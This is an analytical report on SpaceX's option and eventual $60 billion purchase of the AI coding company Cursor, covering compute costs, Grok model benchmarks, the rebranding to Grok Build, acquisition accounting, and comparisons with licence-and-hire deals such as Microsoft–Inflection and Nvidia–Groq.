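Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the SpaceX deal "blindsided" the investors because it emerged only at the end of the fundraising. By then, Cursor was reportedly hours from closing the round, according to *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both*, an analysis by the technology research firm Futurum Group. Cursor had signed its confidentiality agreement with SpaceX on 6 April, so it was probably negotiating with both SpaceX and the investors for about two weeks. Cursor never announced the round.

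Cursor's talks with investors probably strengthened its position, because SpaceX had to offer more than $50 billion to be taken seriously. The AI Corner newsletter's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* took the parallel fundraising as a sign that Cursor had real choices and had not yet decided to sell.

### Other buyers and independence

Quartz reported that Microsoft had also considered buying Cursor but decided against a formal bid. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, a competing coding tool with 4.7 million paying subscribers, and Visual Studio Code, the editor Cursor is based on. A purchase by Microsoft would probably have faced a much harder antitrust review than SpaceX's did.

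OpenAI had been interested for longer and looked into buying Cursor in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz wrote that Cursor's leaders turned down two approaches from OpenAI because they wanted the company to stay independent. No report mentions a formal offer from anyone else in April 2026, so Cursor's realistic choice was between SpaceX and the funding round.

A lack of money did not force Cursor to sell. At the end of its financial year in January, it had $3.1 billion in total assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and about $550 million in liabilities, according to prospectus figures reported in *SpaceX's IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026). The research firm Sacra wrote that Cursor expected its annualized revenue to pass $6 billion by the end of 2026, about three times the April figure.

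An independent Cursor would probably have needed to go public eventually so that its investors could sell their shares. Some investors told Fortune that a listing was the only natural outcome, but they thought Cursor would first have to fix its "unit economics", the profit or loss it makes on each customer.

### Buying models from competitors

Cursor charges most customers a fixed monthly price but pays its model suppliers according to use. Its Pro plan costs $20 a month. If Cursor owes suppliers $25 for one Pro customer's use in a month, it loses $5 on that customer before paying its own staff.

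Now suppose Cursor's own model, Composer, can do half of the same programmer's work at a fifth of the cost. Cursor then pays $12.50 to the supplier and spends $2.50 on running Composer, which leaves $5 of the subscription. The costs in this example are invented, but Sacra described the same effect in Cursor's business. By April 2026, Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin, meaning its revenue just exceeded the direct cost of providing the service. Sacra attributed this to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models. Cursor made money on large companies but still lost money on individual developers.

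Suppliers that sold their own coding tools had a cost advantage over Cursor. Cursor pays Anthropic's selling price when a programmer uses Claude in Cursor, while Anthropic bears only the cost of running its model when the same programmer uses Claude Code.

Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualized revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. It also changed the way many programmers worked, because they could give an agent a whole task from the command line without opening an editor like Cursor. Sacra wrote that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority. The Information, a technology news site, headlined its account of the SpaceX deal with the words "Anthropic and Compute Costs Loomed Large".

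A better model of its own would also reduce the damage to Cursor if Anthropic or OpenAI cut off its access to their models. In April 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, another AI coding company, for $3 billion. While that deal was pending, Anthropic, which also supplied Cursor, cut off Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The AI Corner.

### Composer's Chinese base model

Cursor had built Composer 2 by taking Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and training it further for programming. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means Moonshot publishes the numbers that make up the trained model so that others can download and change it. Starting with Kimi saved Cursor much of the cost of the first stage of training, which is usually the most expensive.

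Training a model from scratch would free Cursor from relying on another company's base model, but it takes far more computing capacity than adapting an existing one.

### What the computing capacity was worth

SpaceX has not disclosed how much capacity it gave Cursor, so any estimate needs an assumed number of chips and a price.

In June, Truell told a Cursor conference that a new model built with SpaceX had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), a Chinese news report. That makes 100,000 a reasonable round number, although the model was a joint project and Cursor did not have the chips to itself.

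Anthropic's contract with SpaceX provides a price. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, with a lower fee in the first two months while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. The calculation is short:

- $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 GPUs = about $3,850 per GPU a month
- $3,850 ÷ 730 hours in a month = about $5.27 per GPU an hour
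- $3,850 × 100,000 GPUs = about $385 million a month

Other prices give lower results. In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated the size of the AI market using a rate of $3.33 per GPU-hour, based on the median price specialised cloud companies charged in 2025. Hypercall's lowest rate for an H100 was $2.00.

| Price used | Per GPU an hour | 100,000 GPUs for a month | 100,000 GPUs from 19 April to 14 August |
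|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract | $5.27 | $385 million | $1.5 billion |
| Median rental price in 2025 | $3.33 | $243 million | $0.9 billion |
| Hypercall's lowest H100 price | $2.00 | $146 million | $0.6 billion |

The last column assumes that Cursor had all 100,000 chips from the signing of the option agreement to the closing, which probably overstates its access. Even on that assumption, the capacity was worth at most about $1.5 billion, well below Hypercall's estimate of $5 billion to $10 billion.

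The price in Anthropic's contract probably overstates what Cursor's chips are worth. It also covers ordinary processors, data storage and fast network connections. SpaceX did not specify which Nvidia GPUs Anthropic rents, and newer models cost much more than the H100s that Cursor would use, according to ABI Research. Anthropic signed for three years, although either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic pays in cash, while Cursor contributed staff, data and software code.

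But a rental price can understate what the chips were worth to a company that could not easily get them elsewhere. Few data centres have 100,000 GPUs connected closely enough to train one model, and their owners mostly use the GPUs themselves or have already rented them out.

By the same estimate, the funding round would not have solved Cursor's problem. In April, Cursor's revenue was about $167 million a month, less than half the cost of 100,000 GPUs at Anthropic's price. The $2 billion from investors would have paid for about five months of that capacity, or eight months at the 2025 median price. Cursor could have afforded one large training run, but repeating it every few months would have used up its cash.

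### What Cursor had by the closing

Cursor got its computing capacity quickly. ABI Research wrote that the compute agreement covered training Composer 2.5, the next version of Cursor's own model, on Colossus. By 16 June, less than two months after signing, Truell had also announced that the companies had finished training their joint model, which they built from scratch rather than from a Chinese base model. It had 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

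The evidence that the extra capacity produced better models is weaker, because it comes from a company's memo about its own unreleased model rather than from independent tests. 鲍's article on a Chinese financial news site, *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*, cited the internal memo, which The Information had obtained. According to the memo, the joint model could compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some measures, and the companies had delayed its release to make it more efficient.

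Cursor gave no test results when it announced the closing either. It promised customers "more capable models at lower cost" and pointed to its access to SpaceX's GPUs. Its best argument is from April, when it wrote that each earlier increase in compute had made its models meaningfully more capable. That makes further gains plausible, but doesn't show how large they were or whether Composer had caught up with the models Cursor buys.

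Cursor also had some protection if SpaceX changed its mind. The $10 billion payment, which The AI Corner called a "floor", was five times what investors were offering in the funding round, and Cursor would not have had to issue any shares for it. Unlike an investment, the payment would probably have counted as taxable income. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, Cursor would have kept at least $7.9 billion before any state tax, almost four times the investors' offer.

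Cursor had neither the $10 billion nor the $2 billion until the option agreement ended. If SpaceX had inspected the company and then declined to buy it, investors would have wondered what SpaceX had found. Cursor would have been rich, but it might have struggled to raise its next funding round.

### Independence and future growth

Cursor's leaders had turned OpenAI away to stay independent, but they gave up that independence to SpaceX. Garfinkle reported that Musk held 85% of SpaceX's votes before the listing. Musk can therefore decide which models Cursor promotes, how much it charges and whether it remains a separate product.

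SpaceX also decides how much computing capacity Cursor gets. Cursor could enforce the compute agreement, but as a subsidiary it has to compete for chips with Grok and with customers such as Anthropic, and it has no practical way to sue its owner.

Cursor's owners gave up most of their claim on its future growth. Under the exclusivity terms, they could not seek a higher bid between April and August, however fast revenue grew. If Cursor had reached its revenue forecast of $6 billion and investors had still paid 25 times revenue, as in the April funding talks, it would have been worth $150 billion by the end of 2026. At 10 times revenue, it would have been worth $60 billion, SpaceX's price. A fast-growing company's multiple often falls as it gets larger, so the $150 billion valuation may overstate what the owners gave up.

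The owners still benefit from Cursor's growth through their SpaceX shares, but only slightly. Including employees' options and stock units, they received about 3.4% of SpaceX. If Cursor's value rises by another $60 billion and SpaceX's value rises by the same amount, they gain about $2 billion. They would have gained nearly all of the $60 billion if they had kept Cursor.

Cursor's owners became less dependent on a single coding product, which Claude Code had overtaken within months. But they now have a large holding in another single company, SpaceX, whose share price depends on rockets, satellites and Musk's decisions as well as AI. Employees are especially exposed, because their salaries and much of their savings now depend on SpaceX. Owners who wanted to diversify had to wait before selling their shares.

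### Customers

Cursor had more than a million paying customers in April, and 70% of the 1,000 largest American companies used it, according to The Next Web's *Cursor is raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). Many of them valued the choice of models. A programmer could use Claude for one task and a model from OpenAI or Google for another without changing tools.

The sale gave customers reason to doubt that this would last. Futurum Group expected companies that use Cursor to face about six months of uncertainty over who their supplier would be. It thought they would have to renegotiate equal treatment of all models and where their data would go, both of which they had taken for granted.

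The second concern had a clear basis, because SpaceX planned to use Cursor's records of programmers' work to improve Grok. A bank or a drug company may not want its software plans used to train another company's model. Its contract with Cursor may forbid this, but it would have to check.

Futurum Group predicted how buyers would react but did not report that any had left. Revenue figures are little help in determining whether any did, because SpaceX combines Cursor's results with those of its other AI products.

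### Model suppliers

Cursor's clearest loss was access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI decided to stop supplying after the deal closed. The AI Corner had listed protection against a supplier's withdrawal as a benefit of the SpaceX deal. The deal instead caused OpenAI's withdrawal, although it also gave Cursor the means to train a replacement. Customers who wanted OpenAI's models would have to use another tool.

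Anthropic had more to lose from a similar step. It had cut off Windsurf when a competitor was about to buy the company, and SpaceX was now a competitor too. But Anthropic also rented about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX, which could end the contract on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Cursor, SpaceX could respond by taking back the chips, though it would lose $1.25 billion a month in revenue.

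## What SpaceX gained and paid

SpaceX was weak in AI coding when it signed the option agreement. It owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, but developers were turning away from its models. Grok's traffic on OpenRouter had fallen by about 90% since late 2025.

### SpaceX's own attempts at a coding tool

SpaceX first tried to catch up by hiring two of Cursor's engineering leads, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, in March 2026. They knew how to build a coding product, but they could not bring Cursor's customers, data or models. About a month later, before the two could have built much, SpaceX signed a deal with Cursor itself.

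SpaceX still released its own coding agent, Grok Build, in May. According to xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*, the agent runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A programmer can ask for a plan, then approve, comment on or rewrite it before the agent changes any code. SpaceX offered an early test version to subscribers on its more expensive Grok and X tiers. Claude Code was well established by then.

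Granda called the Cursor deal an admission that xAI was far behind. He argued that a company with competitive models would not pay an outside team $10 billion or more to train coding models on its own chips. He also thought the departure of xAI's founders and a later restructuring had disrupted its work at a critical time.

On the day the purchase closed, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. SpaceX had written in its prospectus that Grok reached the level of the best models within two years of its first release, but that claim concerned a test of science questions, not coding.

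### Why SpaceX took an option first

In its prospectus, SpaceX called Cursor "a compelling extension" of its strategy of owning computing capacity, models and applications together. That explains why it wanted the company. The explanations for why it took an option instead of buying at once come from reporters and analysts, although some of the terms SpaceX published support them.

Most of these explanations involve the stock market listing. Rallies' *SpaceX to Spend $60 Billion on AI Coding Startup Cursor*, a brief item on an investment site, attributed the wait to the IPO. One reported motive was to avoid reworking the listing documents, which SpaceX had filed confidentially 18 days before signing with Cursor.

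US rules can require a company that is selling shares to include audited accounts of a large business it has bought or will probably buy. To decide whether the business is large enough, the company compares the price with its own market value or, if it has no market value yet, with its total assets. Cursor's price was 3.4% of the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, but a much larger share of SpaceX's assets. A firm agreement in April could therefore have forced SpaceX to add Cursor's accounts and delay the listing.

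The option only partly spared SpaceX this work, because it still published some figures from Cursor's balance sheet.

The other reported reason for waiting was to pay in publicly traded shares. SpaceX confirmed the method of payment but did not give it as a reason for waiting. The explanation is still plausible, because Cursor's owners would otherwise have had to accept shares without a market price.

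According to Granda, SpaceX wanted to test the joint work first, and it did see some results before it decided. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, developed with SpaceX's chips (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B*). But SpaceX did not wait for customers to try the joint model, so the listing explains the timing better than the wish to test does.

### Data for training Grok

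SpaceX told investors that coding produces "context-rich, verifiable data". For example, a programmer might ask for a function that sorts invoices by date, find that the model's first version fails when a date is missing, describe the problem and accept the second version. Cursor's record would then contain the request, the failed attempt, the reason it failed and a working solution, whereas published code usually shows only the solution.

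Engineers can turn such a record into an exercise for a new model. The model writes its own function, a computer runs it on test invoices, and the model receives a reward if the results are correct. No person has to grade the answer, so the model can practise on a great many exercises.

Granda wrote that Cursor had already trained Composer on its users' data, and Composer's quality is the best evidence that the method works. But according to Deutscher, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version. Synthetic tasks are artificial exercises, which SpaceX could have produced without buying Cursor. Real user data may still help engineers choose which exercises to create.

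Customers also limit what SpaceX can use. Before the sale, Cursor promised not to train models on the code of customers who turned on its privacy mode, which companies could do for all their staff. The large companies whose software would probably improve Grok the most are also the most likely to use this mode, so the available records come disproportionately from individuals and small firms.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply models to Cursor, also limit how SpaceX can use Cursor's data. Both forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. When a programmer uses Claude in Cursor, the record contains many of Claude's answers, which SpaceX cannot freely use to train Grok.

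The data is therefore useful, but there is less of it than you would expect from Cursor's number of users. SpaceX did not tell investors how many of those users allow training on their code.

### Access to professional programmers

SpaceX also expected Cursor to bring Grok to professional programmers. More than a million people used Cursor every day, and they could try a new model by choosing it from a menu.

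SpaceX started using this channel before it owned Cursor. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Cursor offered the model on all its plans the same day, though not yet in the European Union, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On an earnings call on 4 August, SpaceX (2026) reported that token use of its models had tripled after the release. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said business customers had responded very positively.

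That increase started from a low level. Even if Grok's traffic on OpenRouter had tripled from its April figure, it would have been less than a third of its late 2025 peak. Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand, because one agent working through a long task can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking short questions. Promotions can also raise token counts, and when Grok 4.6 came out in August, SpaceX doubled the usage included in Cursor and Grok Build subscriptions for a week, according to the technology site tbreak.

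Shotwell also expected a "combined sales capability". Cursor already had contracts with most of the largest American companies, so its sales staff could also offer them Grok. SpaceX has not published figures on these sales.

### Demand for SpaceX's chips

The third benefit SpaceX claimed was steady demand for inference, the computing needed to run a trained model. Coding agents use a lot of inference because they read many files, write code, test it and try again. A data centre costs almost as much when its chips are idle, so its owner benefits from customers who use it every day.

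By August, however, SpaceX had no trouble finding customers to rent its chips. New contracts to rent out capacity brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, and in the first weeks of July SpaceX signed contracts worth another $6.7 billion over six months. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. SpaceX could therefore have rented the chips that served Cursor to someone else. In June, Deutscher had already questioned how much capacity would be left for Cursor after SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google.

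Cursor would be more valuable as a user of SpaceX's computing capacity if the rental market weakened. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of June and expected more than 2 by the end of the year. Musk thought the total could be closer to 10 than to 5 by the end of 2027, and he expected to need only about 10% of it to train Grok. SpaceX needs customers to use the rest, and Anthropic, one of the largest, can leave on 90 days' notice. Cursor gives SpaceX demand that it controls, but only when programmers choose Grok or Composer over models that run on other companies' chips.

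### How good the joint models are

Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5 was the first model SpaceX trained with Cursor. It is very probably the 1.5-trillion-parameter model Truell described in June. Musk called it "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, and SpaceX published a chart in which it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several tests. But Axios pointed out that Opus was no longer Anthropic's top model family.

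Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. The scores below come from tbreak:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Competitor | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9% | 70.5% (Anthropic's Fable 5 Max) | −0.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 61.3% | 63.6% (Anthropic's Fable 5 Max) | −2.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5% | 56.7% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max) | +0.8 |
| DeepSWE | 65.9% | 73% (OpenAI) | −7.1 |
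| Terminal-Bench | 26% | 34.6% (OpenAI) | −8.6 |

Grok 4.6 was close to the leading models on three tests and clearly behind on two. It trailed most on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model carries out tasks in a terminal, the kind of work programmers give to Claude Code and Grok Build. The near tie on CursorBench counts for less because it is Cursor's own test. The technology site VentureBeat, cited by tbreak, judged Grok 4.6 clearly better than Grok 4.5 but not generally ahead of competitors.

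Grok's clearest advantage was its price. SpaceX charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.6, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that reads 5 million tokens and writes half a million would cost $13 with Grok and $40 with GPT. The actual difference in cost depends on how many tokens each model needs for the same task. SpaceX may also have accepted smaller profits to keep the price low and win customers.

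These results show that SpaceX became competitive in coding within four months of signing with Cursor. Cursor's contribution is harder to measure, because SpaceX was also adding computing capacity quickly and would have improved Grok anyway. Cursor probably helped substantially, since the gains came in coding, which it knew best and where SpaceX had previously had little success.

In August, Musk announced plans for Grok 4.7 within about a month and Grok 5 before the end of the year. He said SpaceX would train Grok 5 on all the data the company had produced in 25 years, which he expected to make the model "by far the best engineer". That part of the plan depends more on SpaceX's rocket and satellite data than on Cursor's data.

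### The end of the Cursor name

SpaceX did not discuss how it would combine the products until the deal closed. When shareholders asked about this on the August call, Musk declined to answer because he did not want to get ahead of the regulators. A week later, Cursor's managers told staff about plans to merge teams and perhaps drop the brand from future software, Forrester reported.

SpaceX dropped Cursor's name on 30 November but kept much of its technology. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that Cursor is now called Grok Build, after the coding agent SpaceX had launched in May. Cursor's editor became the desktop version of Grok Build, and SpaceX rebuilt its terminal tool around Cursor's "agent harness", the software that gives a model its instructions and lets it open files and run programs.

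The change was small for customers at first. *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for software teams, advised teams to find where they type "@Cursor" to call the agent in programs such as Slack, because they should type "@Build" instead from 7 December. Existing scripts should keep working. SpaceX also added a command that copies a programmer's settings from Claude Code, making it easier to switch from Anthropic's tool.

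SpaceX has so far kept the choice of models that many customers valued. The terminal tool now also runs models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI's models were still available in early December, after the companies extended the cutoff planned for 12 November without announcing a new date.

### Cursor in SpaceX's accounts

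Cursor became part of a business that was growing quickly for other reasons. In the third quarter, SpaceX renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence" and reported about $1.1 billion more revenue for it than analysts had expected, according to Gerut. AI overtook Starlink (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*), and SpaceX made its first profit as a listed company. Its results release gave no separate figure for Cursor.

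Cursor's revenue will probably remain a small part of SpaceX's total. In August, SpaceX forecast that its December revenue, including Cursor's, would reach an annual rate of $100 billion, and that renting out computing capacity would be the largest source of growth. Outside firms estimated Cursor's annual rate in May and June at $2.6 billion to $4 billion, which would be 3% to 4% of SpaceX's forecast.

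SpaceX also had to record the purchase in its accounts. A buyer estimates the value of everything it can identify in the acquired company, such as cash, software and customer contracts. It records the rest of the price as goodwill, which covers things like the skills of the staff and expected future business.

The price in the accounts is lower than $60 billion because most of the value of awards that employees still have to earn counts as future pay. The 391 million shares SpaceX issued at closing were worth about $50 billion at the average share price. Vested options add to this amount, and shares that founders and staff agreed to earn again reduce it. Cursor's assets exceeded its liabilities by about $2.6 billion in January. On these figures, SpaceX paid roughly $48 billion for software, customer relationships, the brand and goodwill.

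SpaceX has to spread the cost of the software and customer relationships it acquired over the years it expects to benefit from them, which lowers its reported profit each year. Goodwill stays on the books at full value unless Cursor's prospects worsen, in which case SpaceX must write it down and report a loss. SpaceX will also have to quickly write off any value it assigned to the Cursor name, since it stopped using the name after three and a half months.

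### Objections to the purchase

Granda's main objection in April was that SpaceX kept spending on an AI business with no clear way to catch up. SpaceX had acquired xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, and xAI had spent $13 billion on chips and data centres in 2025. In March it paid off about $17.5 billion of debt. Granda thought investors should ask whether the money for Cursor would do more good in Starlink or in Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket.

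SpaceX paid in shares, so buying Cursor diluted its shareholders but took almost no cash away from its rockets and satellites. Grok's results since July also weaken Granda's claim that the gap with competitors was not narrowing. Morningstar, like Granda, doubted SpaceX's valuation, but it expected the purchase to speed up improvements to Grok.

Rallies warned in June that the purchase could increase SpaceX's losses before it brought any benefit. SpaceX instead reported an operating profit of $2.8 billion for the third quarter. That does not show that Cursor is profitable, because income from rented chips could easily have offset a loss at Cursor.

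SpaceX could also lose the people it paid for. xAI's founders had left, and Cursor's engineers have skills that any AI company would want. Many of them have a strong reason to stay for now, because they lose their unvested stock units if they leave early. Those units were worth about $3.8 billion at the average share price before closing, but the incentive to stay weakens as they vest.

Customers can leave more easily than staff, and they may do so if SpaceX pushes them towards Grok, as Granda feared. So far, SpaceX has instead added competitors' models to its terminal tool. But it has put Grok's name on the product and earns more when customers choose its own models, so the risk remains.

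The most serious objection is that Cursor made a claim in SpaceX's prospectus easier for new shareholders to believe. SpaceX estimated its possible markets at $28.5 trillion a year and attributed $22.7 trillion of that, or 80%, to AI applications for businesses, though it had few such products of its own. Granda valued SpaceX's rockets and satellites at about $1.5 trillion and considered the rest of its rumoured $2 trillion valuation a "narrative premium" that depended mainly on xAI.

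Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas held nearly the opposite view in August. He wrote that very few investors believed in SpaceX's AI business beyond renting out chips, and that the shares therefore undervalued it. The two assessments are four months apart, and SpaceX's shares had fallen well below their June peak by the time Jonas wrote. SpaceX had disclosed the main risks, warning investors that its AI business was at an early stage and that it might not buy Cursor. But shareholders still cannot check whether Cursor is growing as Jonas expects, because SpaceX does not report Cursor's revenue separately.

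## Comparison with AI licensing and hiring deals

SpaceX bought all of Cursor. Since 2024, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have often licensed technology and hired staff from start-ups instead of buying them, and some have paid billions of dollars for such deals. Lawyers, including the firm Mintz (2026), call this a "reverse acquihire". In an ordinary acquihire, a company buys a small firm mainly to get its staff.

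### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Companies seldom publish these contracts. The fullest public description of one is in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Inflection made a chatbot called Pi and the language model behind it. In March 2024, the deal between the two companies had five parts:

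1. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
2. Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its technology in return for a fee. Inflection could still use the technology itself.
3. For a further payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
4. Microsoft enlarged an existing credit line to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
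5. Microsoft promised that some of the engineers it had hired would help Inflection with technical problems for a transition period.

The regulator removed the sums from the published decision. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, put the licence fee at $620 million and the payment for the legal waiver at $30 million.

Microsoft could have tried to hire the engineers without paying Inflection, because California, where many AI start-ups are based, generally does not let employers stop their staff from joining a competitor. But Inflection could have sued over its trade secrets if the engineers had rebuilt its models at Microsoft, and its investors would have owned a company with almost no staff. The licence and the waiver removed the legal risk, and the fee compensated the investors.

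A licence fee goes to the start-up, which then passes it on to investors, for example as a dividend or by buying back shares, whereas the buyer in a merger pays shareholders directly. The start-up may owe corporate tax on the fee first. At the US federal rate of 21%, a fee of $1 billion could leave $790 million to distribute, although past losses often reduce the tax. Cursor's merger did not incur this corporate tax.

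Inflection used its $650 million fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had put in, according to a Reuters report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). Even if the whole fee went to investors, it would cover only about $433 million of investment at that rate. Less than a year earlier, Inflection had raised roughly $1.3 billion, according to a September 2026 legal analysis by the National Association of Attorneys General. Most of that money therefore cannot have earned the same return. Microsoft was itself an Inflection investor.

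Employees fare differently from deal to deal. Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, was generous. Axios reported in December 2025 that about 90% of Groq's staff were moving to Nvidia. They would receive cash for their vested shares and, for their unvested shares, Nvidia stock that they would earn over time. Both payments valued Groq at $20 billion, almost three times its valuation in that autumn's funding round. About 50 people would be paid their whole package in cash at once.

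Staff who remained at Groq would also receive money for their vested shares and a financial interest in the continuing business. Groq dropped the minimum period that new employees normally have to work before any of their shares vest. Outside shareholders would be paid in instalments until the end of 2026 and kept their Groq shares.

### The main deals

Three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), listed most of the important cases in a February letter to the antitrust agencies. The table adds Nvidia's August 2026 deal with Poolside, an AI coding start-up. Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, differed from the others because Meta bought shares.

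| Date | Deal | Payment | Who moved | What became of the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft–Inflection | $650 million | Almost all staff | New managers turned to business customers |
| June 2024 | Amazon–Adept | Not published | Founders and about two thirds of staff | Gave up training large models to concentrate on software agents |
| August 2024 | Google–Character.AI | Reportedly about $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers | Kept its chatbot app and relied more on other companies' models |
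| June 2025 | Meta–Scale AI | $14.3 billion for 49% of the shares | Chief executive and some staff | Lost customers and cut jobs |
| July 2025 | Google–Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | Cognition bought it the same month |
| December 2025 | Nvidia–Groq | $17 billion | About 90% of staff | Kept its cloud service under a new chief executive |
| August 2026 | Nvidia–Poolside | $6 billion | 109 staff | Stayed outside Nvidia's ownership |

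Other deals were smaller. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* lists Amazon's 2024 arrangement with Covariant, a robotics company, and three of its co-founders. In September 2025, Nvidia spent more than $900 million to hire Enfabrica's chief executive and license its technology for connecting AI chips.

Windsurf is the closest comparison by product, since it and Cursor both made AI code editors. OpenAI's exclusive right to complete its $3 billion purchase of Windsurf expired in July 2025. Google immediately hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and members of the research team, and took a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf technology.

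Most of Windsurf's employees stayed behind and did not know whether they would share in the $2.4 billion. Three days later, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy what was left, including the product, the brand and the customer contracts. It promised that every remaining employee would benefit financially from the sale. A deal like Google's would have given SpaceX Truell and his researchers, but not the Cursor customers through whom it wanted to sell Grok.

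Windsurf also had little protection when OpenAI dropped its plan to buy the company. OpenAI is not known to have paid Windsurf anything, whereas Cursor would have received $10 billion if SpaceX had decided not to buy it.

Nvidia's deal with Poolside became public a week after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid to license Poolside's software for building models, and that the letter describing the deal explicitly states that it is not an acquisition. Nvidia paid a tenth of Cursor's price, or about $55 million for each person it hired. The per-person figure exaggerates what Nvidia paid for the people, since the licence also had value, but it shows how far these payments exceed ordinary recruitment costs.

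Nvidia may make another such deal with Reflection AI, a start-up in which it holds an $800 million stake. The two companies were in early talks in October. Citing the *Financial Times*, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* that an acquihire could let Nvidia take the staff and technology without a lengthy review.

Press reports put the Groq deal at $20 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia recorded $17.0 billion, with $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4.0 billion due within a year. The remaining $3 billion is probably mostly Nvidia stock that Groq's former staff still have to earn, which accounting rules treat as future pay.

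Nvidia assigned $2.5 billion of the price to Groq's technology and $14.4 billion to goodwill, which US accounting rules let a company record only when it acquires a business. In its accounts for the quarter ending in April, Nvidia (2026) also listed the unpaid part of the price as "accrued purchase consideration". Nvidia therefore accounted for its licence as the purchase of a business. Antitrust law uses different definitions, so the accounting treatment does not determine whether Nvidia should have reported the deal.

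### Meta's part-purchase of Scale AI

Meta took 49% of Scale's shares, without voting rights, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI laboratory. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Scale paid the money out to its shareholders, including employees with vested shares, and they kept their shares.

On paper, Scale lost less than Inflection or Groq did, but it had a hard year. Warren and colleagues wrote that Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and many others cut ties because they now saw Scale as part of a competitor. Within weeks, Scale dismissed 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors. By December 2025 it had also cut pay, and one investor compared it to a "gutted fish".

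Cursor had a similar problem when OpenAI decided to stop supplying it. Scale's case suggests that selling SpaceX only a minority stake would not have been enough to avoid this, because business partners react to a competitor's influence even when it doesn't own a majority.

### How the arrangements differ

| | Licence-and-hire deal | Meta–Scale AI | SpaceX–Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | A licence and the staff it hires | 49% of the shares and the staff it hires | The whole company |
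| Does the start-up stay whole? | No. It remains a separate company but loses key people | Mostly, without its chief executive | Yes, as a subsidiary |
| Who receives the payment, and how | The start-up, usually in cash, which it passes on to investors | Scale, in cash, which it passed on to shareholders | Cursor's shareholders, in SpaceX shares |
| What ordinary employees receive | It varies. Groq's staff received money for their shares, while most of Windsurf's had to wait for a second buyer | Money for vested shares, though 200 people soon lost their jobs | The same price per share as founders, with unvested awards converted into SpaceX awards |
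| Can the buyer withdraw, and at what cost? | Hardly, because it signs and hires at almost the same time. No exit fee is public | Hardly. No exit fee is public | Before exercise, for $10 billion. Afterwards, only on limited grounds |
| When do regulators see the deal? | Usually after the announcement | Usually after the announcement | Before closing |

The largest difference is the buyer's freedom to withdraw. SpaceX could try out its work with Cursor before deciding whether to buy the company, because Cursor's engineers stayed at Cursor in the meantime. Microsoft could not have reversed its hiring of Inflection's team after working with it for two months.

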